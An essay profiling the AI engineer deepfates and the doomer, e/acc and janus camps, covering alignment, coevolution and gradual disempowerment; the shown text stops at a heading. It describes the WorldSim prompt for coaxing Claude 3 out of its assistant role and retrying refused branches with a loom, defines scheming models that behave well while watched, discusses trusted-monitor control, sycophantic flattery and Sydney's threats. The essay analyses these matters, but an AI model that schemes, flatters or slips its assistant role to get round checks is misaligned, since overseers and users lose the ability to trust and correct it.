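# deepfates on AI alignment, doom and accelerationism

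## Who is deepfates, and which camps are arguing about AI?

deepfates is the pseudonym of an AI engineer, writer and event organiser in San Francisco who posts widely about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their work touches an argument that has grown loud since chatbots became popular: whether advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity, and whether the people building it should slow down or hurry up. Much of the argument turns on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, or what is good. Someone who thinks alignment is unsolved has a reason to fear fast progress, and someone who thinks the worry is overblown has a reason to resent delay.

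deepfates' public record is a mixture of essays, software, parties and jokes, and the kinds run together. deepfates (2026), in *Attention is All You Need*, an essay for the Long Now Foundation, calls the funeral they held for a retired language model "a bit of a prank", and then describes guests who were genuinely mournful.

### Career

In the same essay, deepfates recalls selling books by day and working on AI at night before moving to San Francisco. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, deepfates describes themself as an "AI engineer, writer, and concept artist" whose bots, memes and events have, by their own account, reached hundreds of millions of people.

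From 2023 to 2025 deepfates was hacker in residence at Replicate, a company that hosts open AI models (models whose files anyone can download) so that programmers can run them over the internet. They summed up the job as keeping Replicate weird. They organised eight events at the company's workspace, ran its Twitter account and wrote its newsletter, including *Replicate Intelligence #11*. They also published more than forty models on Replicate. Many were fine-tunes, which are existing models trained further on a smaller set of examples to change how they behave. Several of these produced short videos in the style of Twin Peaks, Pixar or Dune. In these years deepfates also helped to spread the word "slop" for unwanted, low-quality AI-generated content, though they give most of the credit to the programmer Simon Willison. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025.

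deepfates joined Upward Spiral in 2025 as a member of technical staff. There they built tools for producing and sorting synthetic training text and for character training, which shapes a model's personality and values as well as its skills. They call their subject coevolution, how humans and AI change together, and contrast it with research on control. By October 2026 they were also a cofounder of Grove Research.

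### How one model plays many characters

A language model begins as a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would have given the actual next fragment a slightly higher probability. After enough repetitions, the model can write by picking a likely fragment, adding it to the text, and predicting again from the longer text. deepfates describes the result as a library compressed "so hard it has become a crystal", which speaks when someone runs electricity through it.

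A model at this stage, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Given half a recipe, it writes the rest, and given a scene with a villain, it writes more of the villain's behavior. Developers later produce the polite helper that most people know by fine-tuning the model on conversations between a user and an assistant and rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This training makes the helper the default among the many characters the model could write.

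One of deepfates' projects, *You are the assistant now*, illustrates the point. They swapped the user and assistant labels in a set of ChatGPT conversations, without changing the text, and fine-tuned Llama 8B, a small open model, on the result. The new model messages the person first and makes demands. Microsoft Research later released UserLM-8b, a model trained in a similar way on the user's side of conversations.

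The best-known demonstration of this flexibility took place in March 2024, at an evening event held jointly by Replicate and Nous Research, a group that develops open models. Deepfates organised the event, and Karan Malhotra of Nous showed WorldSim, a text prompt that puts Claude 3, which was then Anthropic's newest model, into an unusual role. The Latent Space podcast episode *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* includes much of the talk.

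Malhotra reasoned that a model that predicts well must have absorbed a lot about how the world behaves, even that a bouncy ball bounces, and that predicting with this knowledge amounts to simulating an imagined world. But a chat model keeps producing the assistant instead. Malhotra complained that OpenAI's models of the time had gone through so much training on human feedback that a user had to command or trick them out of the role. Claude 3, whose training used a set of written principles, could be coaxed out of it more gently. Malhotra had also noticed that the standing instructions Amanda Askell of Anthropic had published for Claude were in the third person, describing what "the assistant" is like. This suggested to Malhotra that a user could address the assistant and the simulator behind it separately.

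The WorldSim prompt described the assistant as being in a "CLI mood" (a CLI, or command line interface, is a screen where the user types short commands and the computer prints results). It also described the human as dealing directly with the simulator, and made capital letters, punctuation and even meaning optional. Malhotra then typed ordinary commands for moving between folders, and Claude printed folder names such as documents, downloads and pictures. These folders didn't exist; Claude was predicting the text that would follow such a command. Claude also added a folder of hidden truths without being asked. When Malhotra named a directory of companies, Claude filled it with Apple, Google and others, moved into a folder for Anthropic, and listed a program called worldsim.exe. Malhotra "ran" it and got a welcome message with a menu of commands for creating and destroying things.

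Malhotra first created a universe, then Twitter. He had not specified when Twitter should begin, so it began with the universe and sat empty for 4.5 billion years, until humans evolved, posted the first tweet and started a flame war. He told the audience not to expect the numbers on the screen to be right.

Malhotra ran the demonstration through CLooI, a command-line "loom" made by janus, a pseudonymous explorer of language models. A loom handles a conversation as a branching tree, so if Claude refused or went off track, Malhotra could go back a step, try again and save the branch that worked. The talk of a simulator also owes much to janus, who argued in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that people should think of a predictive model as something that can simulate many characters, not as any one of them.

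deepfates' part was to organise the evening and then to promote it as secret knowledge leaking onto Twitter. A video of the talk passed 800,000 views. Latent Space credit it with setting off a run of similar projects, among them WebSim, which Rob Haisfield presented soon afterwards: the user types any web address, real or invented, and Claude makes up the page. janus used it to put a working-looking Internet Explorer inside another Internet Explorer inside Windows 98.

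Malhotra tentatively believed that WorldSim bypassed the assistant and reached the simulator itself. The talk is good evidence for a weaker claim, that training a model to be an assistant leaves many other characters within reach. The terminal was also a character, since one prompt had called it up and a different prompt would have called up something else. Malhotra's friends had their own WorldSims, and a new one would probably produce quite different commands. deepfates' recollection of the people who mourned Claude 3 Sonnet points slightly the other way. deepfates writes that they knew "vastly different sides" of the model, yet were obviously all talking about the same person.

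### The camps

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, quotes his accusation that the industry is "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people, and "self-improving" means the AI does the research that makes the next AI better. Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the odds of human extinction this decade above ten percent. Samuel Marks, who works on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors, said that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed and that competition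 keeps them building it.

Their opponents call these people doomers, an informal and often mocking word for anyone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity. They argue, roughly, that a modern model's goals are shaped by training rather than written by hand, and that developers cannot yet reliably tell what goals training has produced. They add that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to work against the people in its way. If it is much more capable than they are, they may not get a second chance to correct it.

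The probabilities are the weakest part of this argument. In February 2026, the safety researcher Jesse Hoogland told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu that his "p(doom)", or personal probability of catastrophe, was 10 to 90 percent. He counted as doom both extinction and a future in which a few survivors never recover. Gilman repeats the complaint that Hubinger's ten percent has no visible basis either. But the argument does not need an exact figure, since a one in ten chance of killing everyone would be intolerable in any other industry. Solnit (2026) also notes in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* that some readers thought the resignation was a publicity stunt, because a product that could destroy the world sounds powerful. Coxon had denied this in the post and added that executives play down their fears to the press.

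Many who hold this view come out of the rationalist community, which grew up around the forum LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Even Duncan (2026), whose history *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* is hostile to the community, describes it as the place where today's public warnings about AI took shape. Rationalists try to reason carefully, state beliefs as probabilities, and follow an argument even when its conclusion sounds absurd. They characteristically argue that an AI system can become brilliant at reaching its goals without the goals becoming any kinder, so someone has to solve the problem of goals first. Not every rationalist expects disaster, and LessWrong also carries essays by people with quite different worries.

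Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible with little regulation. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who now runs the hardware company Extropic. The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has put a lot of money into AI safety. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, a transcript from March 2023, Jezos admits that the founders "decided to troll them a bit".

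In the transcript, the founders also make a serious argument that competition and capitalism drive progress, and that progress is good on the whole even though some people get hurt along the way. They think people should work hard to add to it, and they see the alternative as wrecking the system that produces the gains and choosing to "give the keys to a few hall monitors". Their quarrel with the doomers centres on that last point, because accelerationists think a slowdown needs somebody with the power to enforce it, and that this concentration of power is itself dangerous. The founders also appealed to pride. DT Next's *The Automation Race* reprints one founder's wish for "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". The investor Marc Andreessen agreed, put "e/acc" in his profile and named Jezos a patron saint in his manifesto of October 2023.

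Verdon bases this on thermodynamics, presenting acceleration as what nature does when left alone. A reader replying to *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, objects that if everything is nature, then so are altruists and regulators, and e/acc supporters need to explain why nature keeps producing them.

The essay argues that the movement is mostly dead because AI became ordinary, and once everybody agreed that the technology mattered, believing in it no longer set anyone apart. The reply argues instead that e/acc faded because it wanted a technology industry free to build and largely got one. Both explanations have some merit, but the essay overstates the decline. It reports almost no mention of e/acc on popular technology podcasts, yet in April 2026 *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), from Andreessen's firm a16z, carried a debate between Verdon and Vitalik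 Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin spoke for d/acc, which a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. In July Hsu published a long interview with Verdon, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*.

The label has faded, but much of what it stood for is now normal for a large company to believe, and its central demand has reached corporate finance. Maréchal (2026), a critic of the whole outlook, finds in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that SpaceX's pitch to investors draws on the belief that building superintelligence quickly is a moral duty, and argues that such beliefs are no longer fringe.

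The circle around janus is looser than any of these camps and has no manifesto. Its members study models by talking to them, often at great length, and claim this reveals things that short tests and everyday use miss. In their view, the assistant is only the surface, and patient, courteous conversation brings out characters, habits and preoccupations that differ between models and are worth knowing for their own sake. Someone can hold this view whether they think AI will kill everyone or want it developed faster.

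The WorldSim talk shows its difficulty. When the folder of hidden truths appeared, Malhotra attributed it to Claude's ability to predict what Malhotra wanted to see. If so, a long conversation may bring out the user's interests as much as any character the model has. A loom helps a little because it lets the explorer run the same moment many times and see what recurs, but it also lets the explorer keep the best branch and discard the rest.

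## What does deepfates say about alignment and the fear of catastrophe?

A long conversation with a model may well change the user too, if it brings out the user's interests as well as the model's character. This two-way change is what deepfates means by coevolution. Describing their work at Upward Spiral, they write that much alignment research is about control, meaning "making AI follow instructions, locking in human preferences and values", while their own question is "what happens as humans and AI change together".

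This is deepfates' clearest known statement about alignment, and it is very short. It is essentially a complaint about where the effort goes, made by someone in the field. On GitHub, deepfates writes that they "research human-AI alignment". They don't suggest in either place that the danger is imaginary, but they don't estimate its size either, and they have no known p(doom).

### What control is for

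Developers who work on control try to close the gap between what they want a model to do and what it does. For instance, human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter. The developers decide what behaviour they want, train the model towards it, and then test it on new requests. They succeed if it behaves well on those too, even when a user is trying hard to trick it.

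OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" is close to a pure case. Its researchers teach a model the text of their safety rules and train it to reason about them before it answers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of who is working on what, lists this paper under OpenAI and a mitigations team under Google DeepMind. That team bans accounts, trains models to refuse some requests and hardens them against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). DeepMind also has people working on loss of control, and others on amplified oversight, where AI helps human supervisors judge work they could not judge alone.

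So deepfates' "a lot" is fair, at least for the big companies. But some of the work on these lists fits the label badly. DeepMind's interpretability researchers try to find out what is happening inside a model, which is useful whatever the findings are used for. In another of the listed OpenAI papers, researchers gave models bad training examples in one narrow subject, found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated ones, and traced much of the effect to something inside the model that resembled a bad character. Deepfates works on model character too, building tools to shape it. But deepfates has a point that none of these teams takes how models affect the people who use them as its main subject.

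Their definition of control also combines obedience and settled values, which can conflict. An obedient model would help someone poison a relative, but a model with settled values would refuse. Developers want some of both, and much of the job is deciding which should take priority.

"Locking in" is a little unfair as well. When researchers want to be able to correct a model or switch it off, it is usually because they expect to get its values wrong the first time. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had grown up further together, partly to keep present moral mistakes from becoming permanent. A weaker form of the worry still holds. Whoever trains a model has to pick some values for it, and a company that serves one model to hundreds of millions of people influences far more people through that choice than any parent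 or teacher ever has.

### What coevolution adds, and what it leaves out

Controlling AI requires a target, which is usually what people want. deepfates' idea is awkward for control because that target changes. Developers train a model on what people write. Other people then read the model's output, pick up some of its phrases and opinions, and come to expect certain things of a conversation. Developers use their later writing to train the next model, and their changed expectations affect how they rate its answers.

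Suppose someone wants a chatbot to agree with them about half the time, but it agrees nine times in ten. The developers could close this gap by training the chatbot to disagree more. The gap would also close if the user got used to the agreement and came to want that much of it. The user would report being equally satisfied in a survey either way, and only someone who had asked them beforehand would know that their preference had changed. A developer who treats preferences as fixed will miss this kind of change, and that is the best reason to think deepfates is studying something real.

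Success is harder to define. People can study "what happens as humans and AI change together" without wanting any particular outcome. The biological term for this, coevolution, covers flowers and the bees that pollinate them as well as parasites and their hosts. To tell which of these we are getting, somebody has to say what a good outcome for people would look like and keep to that standard as people's tastes change, which already involves a modest amount of what deepfates calls control.

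The contrast also leaves open what to do about a model with bad aims. In the Long Now essay, deepfates calls AIs "scheming", as well as lazy, neurotic and loyal, and says that we gave them our flaws along with our gifts. Safety researchers use "scheming" more specifically, for a model that behaves well while it is being watched because it is pursuing a different goal. deepfates may be right about where this would come from, since models learn from a great many stories about schemers, but a flaw that came from us could do as much damage as any other. deepfates adds that people have to learn to model AI minds as AIs learn to model ours, but a scheming model that can predict its overseers is better placed to fool them.

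There is research on this case, also called control. In this narrower sense, control means precautions that should work even if the model tries to get around them. For example, a weaker model that the developers trust might read everything a stronger one produces and pass anything suspicious to a person before the computer acts on it. These precautions don't lock in anyone's values, so someone who studies coevolution could still welcome them.

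Critics of the circle around janus have a harsher complaint. They think its members believe that keeping very capable AI under human control is both wrong to attempt and bound to fail, and they don't see why the alternative would go any better. deepfates has worked with janus, but their writing about coevolution doesn't commit them to the view these critics describe. deepfates says that other people study control and that they study something else, which doesn't imply that nobody should have an off switch.

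### The Deep Fates program

deepfates' site also has a document that treats deepfates as a threat to civilisation. *Deep Fates program ₅* is fiction, written as a confidential report by the "Memetic Resilience Division" of the Long Now Foundation. The real foundation is a non-profit organisation that encourages long-term thinking, and it has no such division.

The joke depends on the SCP Foundation, a shared fictional world on the internet in which a secret organisation locks up impossible objects and its staff write dry reports on them. A typical report gives the object a number, explains how to contain it, and only then describes it, often with absurd precision. One report describes a three-page handwritten document that produces a compulsion in 72.89 percent of the people who read it to the end.

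In deepfates' version, the object is DF-001, a project to change people's beliefs through "hyperstitional memes", roughly stories that come true because people act on them. AI copies of human personalities spread these stories by joining online communities and passing as ordinary members. DF-001 is in too many places for the division to neutralise, so the division orders its staff to watch deepfates' accounts and isolate any suspected copies. Nobody may talk to a suspected copy without permission from the Millennial Council.

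Some incidents in the report really happened, but the story gives them a different cause. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself Sydney and alarmed users with threats and declarations of love. In the story, it was leaking the secrets of DF-001. Truth Terminal was an AI-run Twitter account whose posts helped set off a rush into a cryptocurrency in late 2024, and the story makes it one of deepfates' agents. Other incidents are plainly invented. After a gathering called Vibecamp, three people report the same dream, in which they talk to themselves from a neighbouring timeline.

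This can be read as satire on AI safety. The division treats anything it can't explain as evidence of how deep the plot goes, and it claims to defend "human cognitive autonomy" while sending employees with abnormal thoughts for "reconditioning". Readers who think safety researchers focus too much on containment will enjoy this. But most of these details are standard for the SCP format, and the piece doesn't mention alignment research or human extinction. It also works fairly well as an advertisement, since it lists deepfates' websites, chatbot and code, and ends by welcoming the reader to the program. It is very weak evidence of what deepfates thinks about doomers.

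The danger in the story is also an odd fit for a satire on doomers, because no machine seizes power and nobody dies. A frightened bureaucrat sees coevolution going badly, as AI characters settle into online life and, over decades or centuries, shift what people believe until nobody is sure of their own history.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar danger. Its argument is the strongest objection to being relaxed about coevolution, because it applies even if no model schemes or disobeys.

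They begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a government that ignores them for too long risks strikes or worse. Even a song or a religion spreads only if people are willing to repeat it. Voting and law matter too, but they are easier to defend when the people who rely on them are also needed.

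AI could weaken this dependence one sensible decision at a time. A company replaces some staff with AI because its competitors have done so. A government that can tax AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are working, much as some governments funded by oil have less reason to listen to their citizens. People get more of their news, art and company from AI, and the ideas that spread best increasingly suit AI systems and their owners. These changes also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can spend their money on lobbying for laws that suit them. By the time people want to reverse the process, they may no longer be able to.

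Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each model do what its owner wants would not be enough to prevent this. So they partly agree with deepfates about control, in that you can solve it for every model and still know very little about what happens to the people. But they think what happens could be a catastrophe, and "Humans and AI change together" is a fair summary of how it would come about.

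The word "together" also makes the two sides sound more equal than they are. A company can replace a model in a few months and choose the new one because it keeps customers paying. People change more slowly, and most of them have no say in which model comes next. When the company changes a chatbot, a user who has arranged their work and friendships around it will probably adapt, and the company will accommodate that user only if enough others complain.

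People can lose influence over their economy and culture even if they never controlled either. Dock workers in 1950 didn't control the shipping industry, but they could keep ships in port by going on strike. So although it's true, as one reply holds, that humanity never had such control to lose, that doesn't help much.

A better reply is that AI could also make people stronger. A tenant with a good AI lawyer has a better chance against a landlord than a tenant with no lawyer. But the landlord can use AI lawyers too, and can probably afford more of them. Whether people end up better off depends on who gets the better systems and whether anyone still needs the people, and we can't infer either from the fact that both sides are adapting.

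deepfates has no known answer to this argument, and in one place they come close to granting its main premise. In the Long Now essay, deepfates writes that we can now "turn electricity directly into the very motive force of society". Until recently that force had to come from people, which gave even quite powerless people something to withhold. If electricity can supply it, then whoever owns the power stations and the models has less need of everybody else. The nearest deepfates comes to a reply is the remark that AIs are here, and so are we, "and we're figuring it out as we go".

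Research on coevolution could still be useful if it tested whether people can go back to doing without AI, which matters more to Kulveit and colleagues' argument than whether they are content. A researcher could record what people want from an AI system before they start using it, and ask them again a year later. An office could stop using its AI for a month and see whether the staff can still do the work.

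deepfates' tools might help in another way, by letting more people influence what models are like. That would answer some of the worry about culture. It would do less about the economy, since a person can help to shape a model's character and still lose their job to it.

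## Is deepfates an accelerationist?

Giving more people a say in what models are like would also appeal to accelerationists, who fear that power over AI will end up in a few hands. deepfates also posts like one. According to The New Atlantis, Beff Jezos introduced e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and deepfates is another pseudonymous tech poster who likes making grand announcements that may or may not be jokes. They have also spent years telling people about new AI models, and plainly enjoyed it, but someone can like AI without wanting it to arrive faster.

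deepfates has no known public statement about e/acc, its leaders or AI regulation. The answer has to come from what they have written about AI in general, and on that evidence they are probably not an accelerationist. They share e/acc's enthusiasm for putting AI in many hands, and they expect AI to speed everything up, but they don't argue that it should.

### The newsletter and open models

The enthusiasm is easiest to see in the newsletter deepfates wrote for Replicate, which began on 24 May 2024. In *Replicate Intelligence #1*, deepfates (2024) offered readers "the DIY hacker stuff" and told them they didn't need more "news bites about the closed AI platforms", because everyone was already talking about those. (A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers can only send it requests.) The issue included a free voice-cloning model, a camera that clips onto glasses and costs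 $20 to build, and a tutorial that works through the open model Llama 3 one operation at a time.

The choice of stories was partly salesmanship. Replicate's business was running open models, and the entry on voice cloning ends with a link to try the model there. To explain the choice, deepfates said that people busy building things had probably missed these stories but heard the other news. Both reasons are practical, so the choice is weak evidence about their politics.

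deepfates wasn't hostile to the closed companies either. The same issue covers research in which Anthropic trained a second, smaller network to pick out recurring patterns in Claude's internal activity. One pattern corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up to ten times its usual strength, Claude began describing itself as the bridge. deepfates thought the best part was that Anthropic let the public talk to this version of Claude, and also pointed readers to a free tool for trying similar experiments on open models.

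deepfates (2024) made larger claims that August, writing in *Replicate Intelligence #9* that anyone with a laptop or a phone could now be "a startup, a brand, a publisher, a movie studio". They also welcomed a paper on federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together using their own data and computers, so nobody needs an enormous data centre. deepfates called this a step towards "democratizing access to frontier AI capabilities".

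There is a good case for open models. People can keep running one after its maker loses interest, and can fine-tune it for uses the maker never planned. Outsiders can also study it. The August issue covers Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 pattern-finding networks that Google released for its small open Gemma models. These networks let a student outside the big companies do the kind of work Anthropic had done on Claude.

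The case against open models also starts from the fact that nobody can take the files back. If a company learns that its closed model is helping people make poison, it can change the model the same day. Copies of an open model stay as they were, and anyone with some skill can fine-tune the refusals out of them. The voice-cloning model could help someone who is losing their voice keep a version of it, but it could also help a fraudster impersonate that person on a call to their mother. deepfates's short bulletin for programmers listed the model's languages and licence but didn't mention fraud. The bulletin may not have been the place to discuss it, but the risk is easy to forget when new models arrive every week.

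People well outside e/acc make a similar case for spreading the power around. In March 2026, as Futurism's *Get Attie Here* (2026) describes, the social network Bluesky announced Attie, an AI app that lets users design their own feeds without writing code. Bluesky's Jay Graber said that AI "should serve people, not platforms" and that open technology puts the power in users' hands. This is close to what deepfates was telling programmers in 2024, and it implies nothing about how fast AI should improve. (One user replied by asking how to block it.)

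### The loop that keeps speeding up

The August newsletter also has some of deepfates' most e/acc-sounding lines. They wrote that "Open source does not slow down" and that language models can automate work people have done by hand for decades, which they called "a great thing for software, and for the world at large".

The rest of the note is less optimistic. deepfates compared a model to a mirror made from the language and videos that people chose to share, so it reflects us, including our biases. People use it to produce pictures, stories and judgments, developers train later models on those, and "common sense will change, and the world will change to match it". deepfates was describing coevolution, which they later had a job studying. They admitted that this might sound depressing, but thought that humans have always remade their surroundings and then carried on. The difference now is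 the pace, since every new capability will "spin that loop a little faster". They added that feedback loops are "very sensitive to initial conditions", and told readers that because it was still early, the future was theirs to shape.

Sensitivity to initial conditions means that a small difference at the start can become a large one later. If a difference doubles with each new generation of models, it grows about a thousandfold in ten generations. People would have about a decade to notice that something is going wrong and correct it if each generation takes a year, but only about ten months if each takes a month.

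If deepfates is right about the loop, that is a reason to take the early rounds slowly. Deepfates didn't draw that conclusion, and instead encouraged readers to make things. An accelerationist could defend this advice by arguing that a slow start gives extra influence to whoever is in charge at the time, and that a thousand people trying things may find a good direction sooner than a committee would. But such experimentation works only if people can tell which direction is good before the loop has moved on.

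A future like this is also harder to shape than deepfates suggests. When tiny differences matter so much, a person's actions can change the outcome, but nobody can predict how.

### The pace layers

By October 2026 deepfates was writing about speed for the Long Now Foundation. Their essay uses an idea from Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the foundation. In Long Now's *Pace Layering* (2025), Brand divides a civilisation into six layers, from fastest-changing to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature.

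Brand got the idea partly from ecologists, who see it at work in a pine forest. A needle changes within a year, the crown of a tree over several years, and the whole forest over about a thousand. In a bad summer the trees can lose needles and grow new ones, hardly affecting the forest. Brand's summary is "Fast learns, slow remembers". The fast parts absorb shocks and introduce changes, while the slow parts limit what the fast ones can do and keep the few changes that turn out to be useful.

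Trouble comes when one layer forces its pace on another. If the fish in a bay increase by five percent a year, a fleet can catch five percent a year indefinitely, but a company that looks only at this year's profit will earn more by catching half. A slower layer has to stop it, such as a government with quotas or a village with a strong custom. Brand warns that if governance and culture let commerce set the pace, the fisheries and forests will be lost. Brand also blames the fall of the Soviet Union on a government that ignored culture and nature while imposing the pace of five-year plans on commerce and art. The point about fish is sound, though the account of the Soviet Union is somewhat simplified.

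In deepfates' account, earlier technologies spread through society gradually. The car was a rich person's toy before it was a big business, and the motorways, traffic laws and suburbs took decades more. deepfates thinks AI will be different because it is "made of the substrate society runs on". It speaks our languages, knows our concepts and can find its way around a bureaucracy. It can focus on the same things as people, tell them what it intends and coordinate with them. deepfates therefore thinks its arrival "accelerates all the pace layers at once". A language model might write a joke, an advertisement, a maintenance schedule for a bridge and a draft law in the same morning.

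If every layer sped up by the same amount, Brand's warning wouldn't apply, because their relative speeds wouldn't change. But nature can't keep up. AI can help a fleet find cod, but the cod will still take years to mature. Governance and culture are also hard to speed up, because some of their value comes from age. A model can draft a constitution in a minute, but people trust an old one partly because it has survived wars, recessions and bad presidents.

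On the other hand, governance may already be too slow. Brand counts the acceleration of commerce among the stresses of our time. A fisheries ministry that used AI to count the fish in a week instead of a year might lower the quota before the stock collapsed. AI would then restore some balance between governance and commerce, provided it helped the ministry as much as it helped the fleet. It may not, since a fleet can usually buy new software sooner than a ministry can.

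deepfates says that AI will speed up society "for better or worse", which is neither a welcome nor a warning. Their affection in the essay goes mostly to slow things. They describe moving to an abandoned commune with thousands of books and decades of notes in the attic, and using what they read to repair the solar panels and work out why the cabins kept filling with smoke. What captivated them in Brand's book was a plan for a library that would last 10,000 years. None of this rules out wanting faster AI, but it would be an odd set of interests for someone who thought the future could look after itself.

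In an earlier post on X, deepfates sounded keener on the fast layers. They wrote that everyone has something to say about nature, but that anyone who wants to stay relevant in the faster layers must "update rapidly, and be correct more often than not". They thought few people are worth listening to about commerce or fashion, because most people's ideas are out of date. In *Pace layers*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) suggested "precisely the opposite": most talk is about the present moment, and true news of nature is very hard to find.

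They are counting different things, so both can be right about fashion if there is a lot of talk about it but very little worth hearing. Sloan is more convincing on nature, though, because anyone can have an opinion about the sea, but it takes decades of measurements to find out that it has warmed by a degree. Either way, deepfates' post is about what it takes to keep up with the fast layers, and someone can be good at keeping up without wanting the pace to increase.

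### Where deepfates and e/acc part

deepfates and e/acc supporters make similar predictions about technology, but e/acc supporters add a moral claim that deepfates has not made. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes the movement's manifesto, which treats technocapitalism as unstoppable and rules out any return to how things were. deepfates also treats the arrival of AI as settled. Breland, in *merchants of death*, describes e/acc supporters as believing that profit-driven innovation is morally good. They need this moral claim, because if nothing could stop technocapitalism there would be little point in campaigning against the people who want to slow it down.

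Deepfates also has personal reasons to be content with the present speed. In 2024, new models were already coming out as fast as deepfates could try them. Deepfates has also held a funeral for a retired model, and so has little to gain from faster progress that would retire its successors sooner.

deepfates' silence on regulation doesn't tell us much, but their enthusiasm for open models has consequences for it. A government can order a company to switch off a closed model, and it can't recall a million downloads. Federated learning could make enforcement harder still, since one enormous data centre is easier to find than fifty ordinary ones. An e/acc supporter who dislikes "hall monitors" would be glad of both. So deepfates may have helped the accelerationists a little, whatever they intended. It would still be consistent to publish small open models and want strict rules for the companies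 building the largest ones.

The question of whether machines may replace people is awkward for e/acc because of its origins. Breland traces the movement to the philosopher Nick Land, who sees capitalism and AI as the same thing and humans as parts it will eventually do without. Today's supporters keep their distance from Land and generally expect a bright future that includes people. But their manifesto celebrates a universe "creating life which constantly expands", and such life could expand without us.

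deepfates' picture has people in it throughout. In the August newsletter, even after the models have changed our common sense and the world along with it, we "go on doing our weird funny little human things". In the Long Now essay, AI fits into our societies, or doesn't, "in the same way that people do", more like a newcomer than a successor. That doesn't guarantee anyone a job or a vote that counts, and deepfates was cheerful about automating a good deal of what people now do at work. They seem to expect that the people will still be around afterwards, and will find something else to do.

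## How does deepfates picture people and language models living together?

In August 2025, deepfates organised a funeral for a language model with janus and Anima Labs, a research lab that janus founded with Antra Tessera. The funeral is the best known of several projects in which deepfates tries out ways for people and models to live together. In these projects, models are characters that people can grow fond of or get sick of, and deepfates leaves open whether they are anything more.

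### The funeral

The model was Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in March 2024. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company warned developers in January 2025 that it would retire the model, and retired it on 21 July. Anthropic no longer runs a retired model for the public, and a program that tries to use one gets an error message.

A few days later deepfates invited people on X to a "funeral party and necromantic resurrection ritual". Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic retired its Claude 3 Sonnet AI* (2025), a reprint of Mashable's report, describes a gauze-wrapped mannequin that represented Sonnet, with flowers people had laid in front of it. Other mannequins, including a headless baby and a figure with a raven on its shoulder, represented other Claude models. The organisers projected Anthropic's retirement notice onto the stage.

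About 200 people came to the warehouse on 2 August, including staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a line from one eulogy, which Kylie Robison had reported in WIRED, "Maybe everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet". One organiser credited another model, Claude 3 Opus, with helping her decide to move to San Francisco.

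deepfates writes that a third party was still running Sonnet, and that the organisers had no idea why or for how long. This was probably because Anthropic's retirement dates apply to the platforms it operates itself, while Amazon and Google, which also sell access to Claude, can set their own.

This made a resurrection possible. People and AI voices would take turns giving eulogies, with Sonnet connected so that it could respond. Everyone would then recite a chant Sonnet had written, a spotlight would hit the mannequin, and Sonnet would answer the people who had just praised it.

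A power surge put the lights out right after the chant. deepfates recalls standing in the dark with a candle, losing the crowd, and suddenly dreading that Sonnet really was gone. deepfates started to hum, and the crowd joined in until the power returned. Sonnet's speech of thanks then played, and the mourners danced. Afterwards deepfates posted that it had been "a close call" but they had "successfully resurrected" the model. They have since attributed this to "collective belief".

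The resurrection was a joke, since the hosts knew all along that the model was running. deepfates places the evening in a San Francisco tradition that includes the Death of Hippie, a mock funeral held in October 1967 by the Diggers, a group of radical street performers. Mock funerals can have a serious point, and the Diggers held theirs partly to complain about the newspapers' treatment of the hippies.

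The grief was real for at least some of the guests, and deepfates seems to have shared it. They write that "this product decision felt like the death of a friend", and in the same sentence call the friend "a bunch of math on a computer somewhere". Later in the essay they set aside whether AI is "really" thinking, is conscious or has a soul, and say that it acts like us either way. The funeral is good evidence that deepfates takes these attachments seriously, but people also mourn things they don't think can suffer, so it doesn't show that deepfates thinks Sonnet could.

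Platformer was partly inclined to put the funeral down to the kind of person who goes to warehouse parties in San Francisco, until OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later and took away the older models. One Reddit user, whose complaint got 10,000 upvotes, said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. By that Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models feels "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

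Attachment isn't always good for people, though. The same column cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations, which found dozens where the chatbot made delusional claims and the user appeared to believe them. Someone in that position might give a moving eulogy because the model mattered to them, so other evidence is needed to show whether they were better off for using it.

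### Is a retired model dead?

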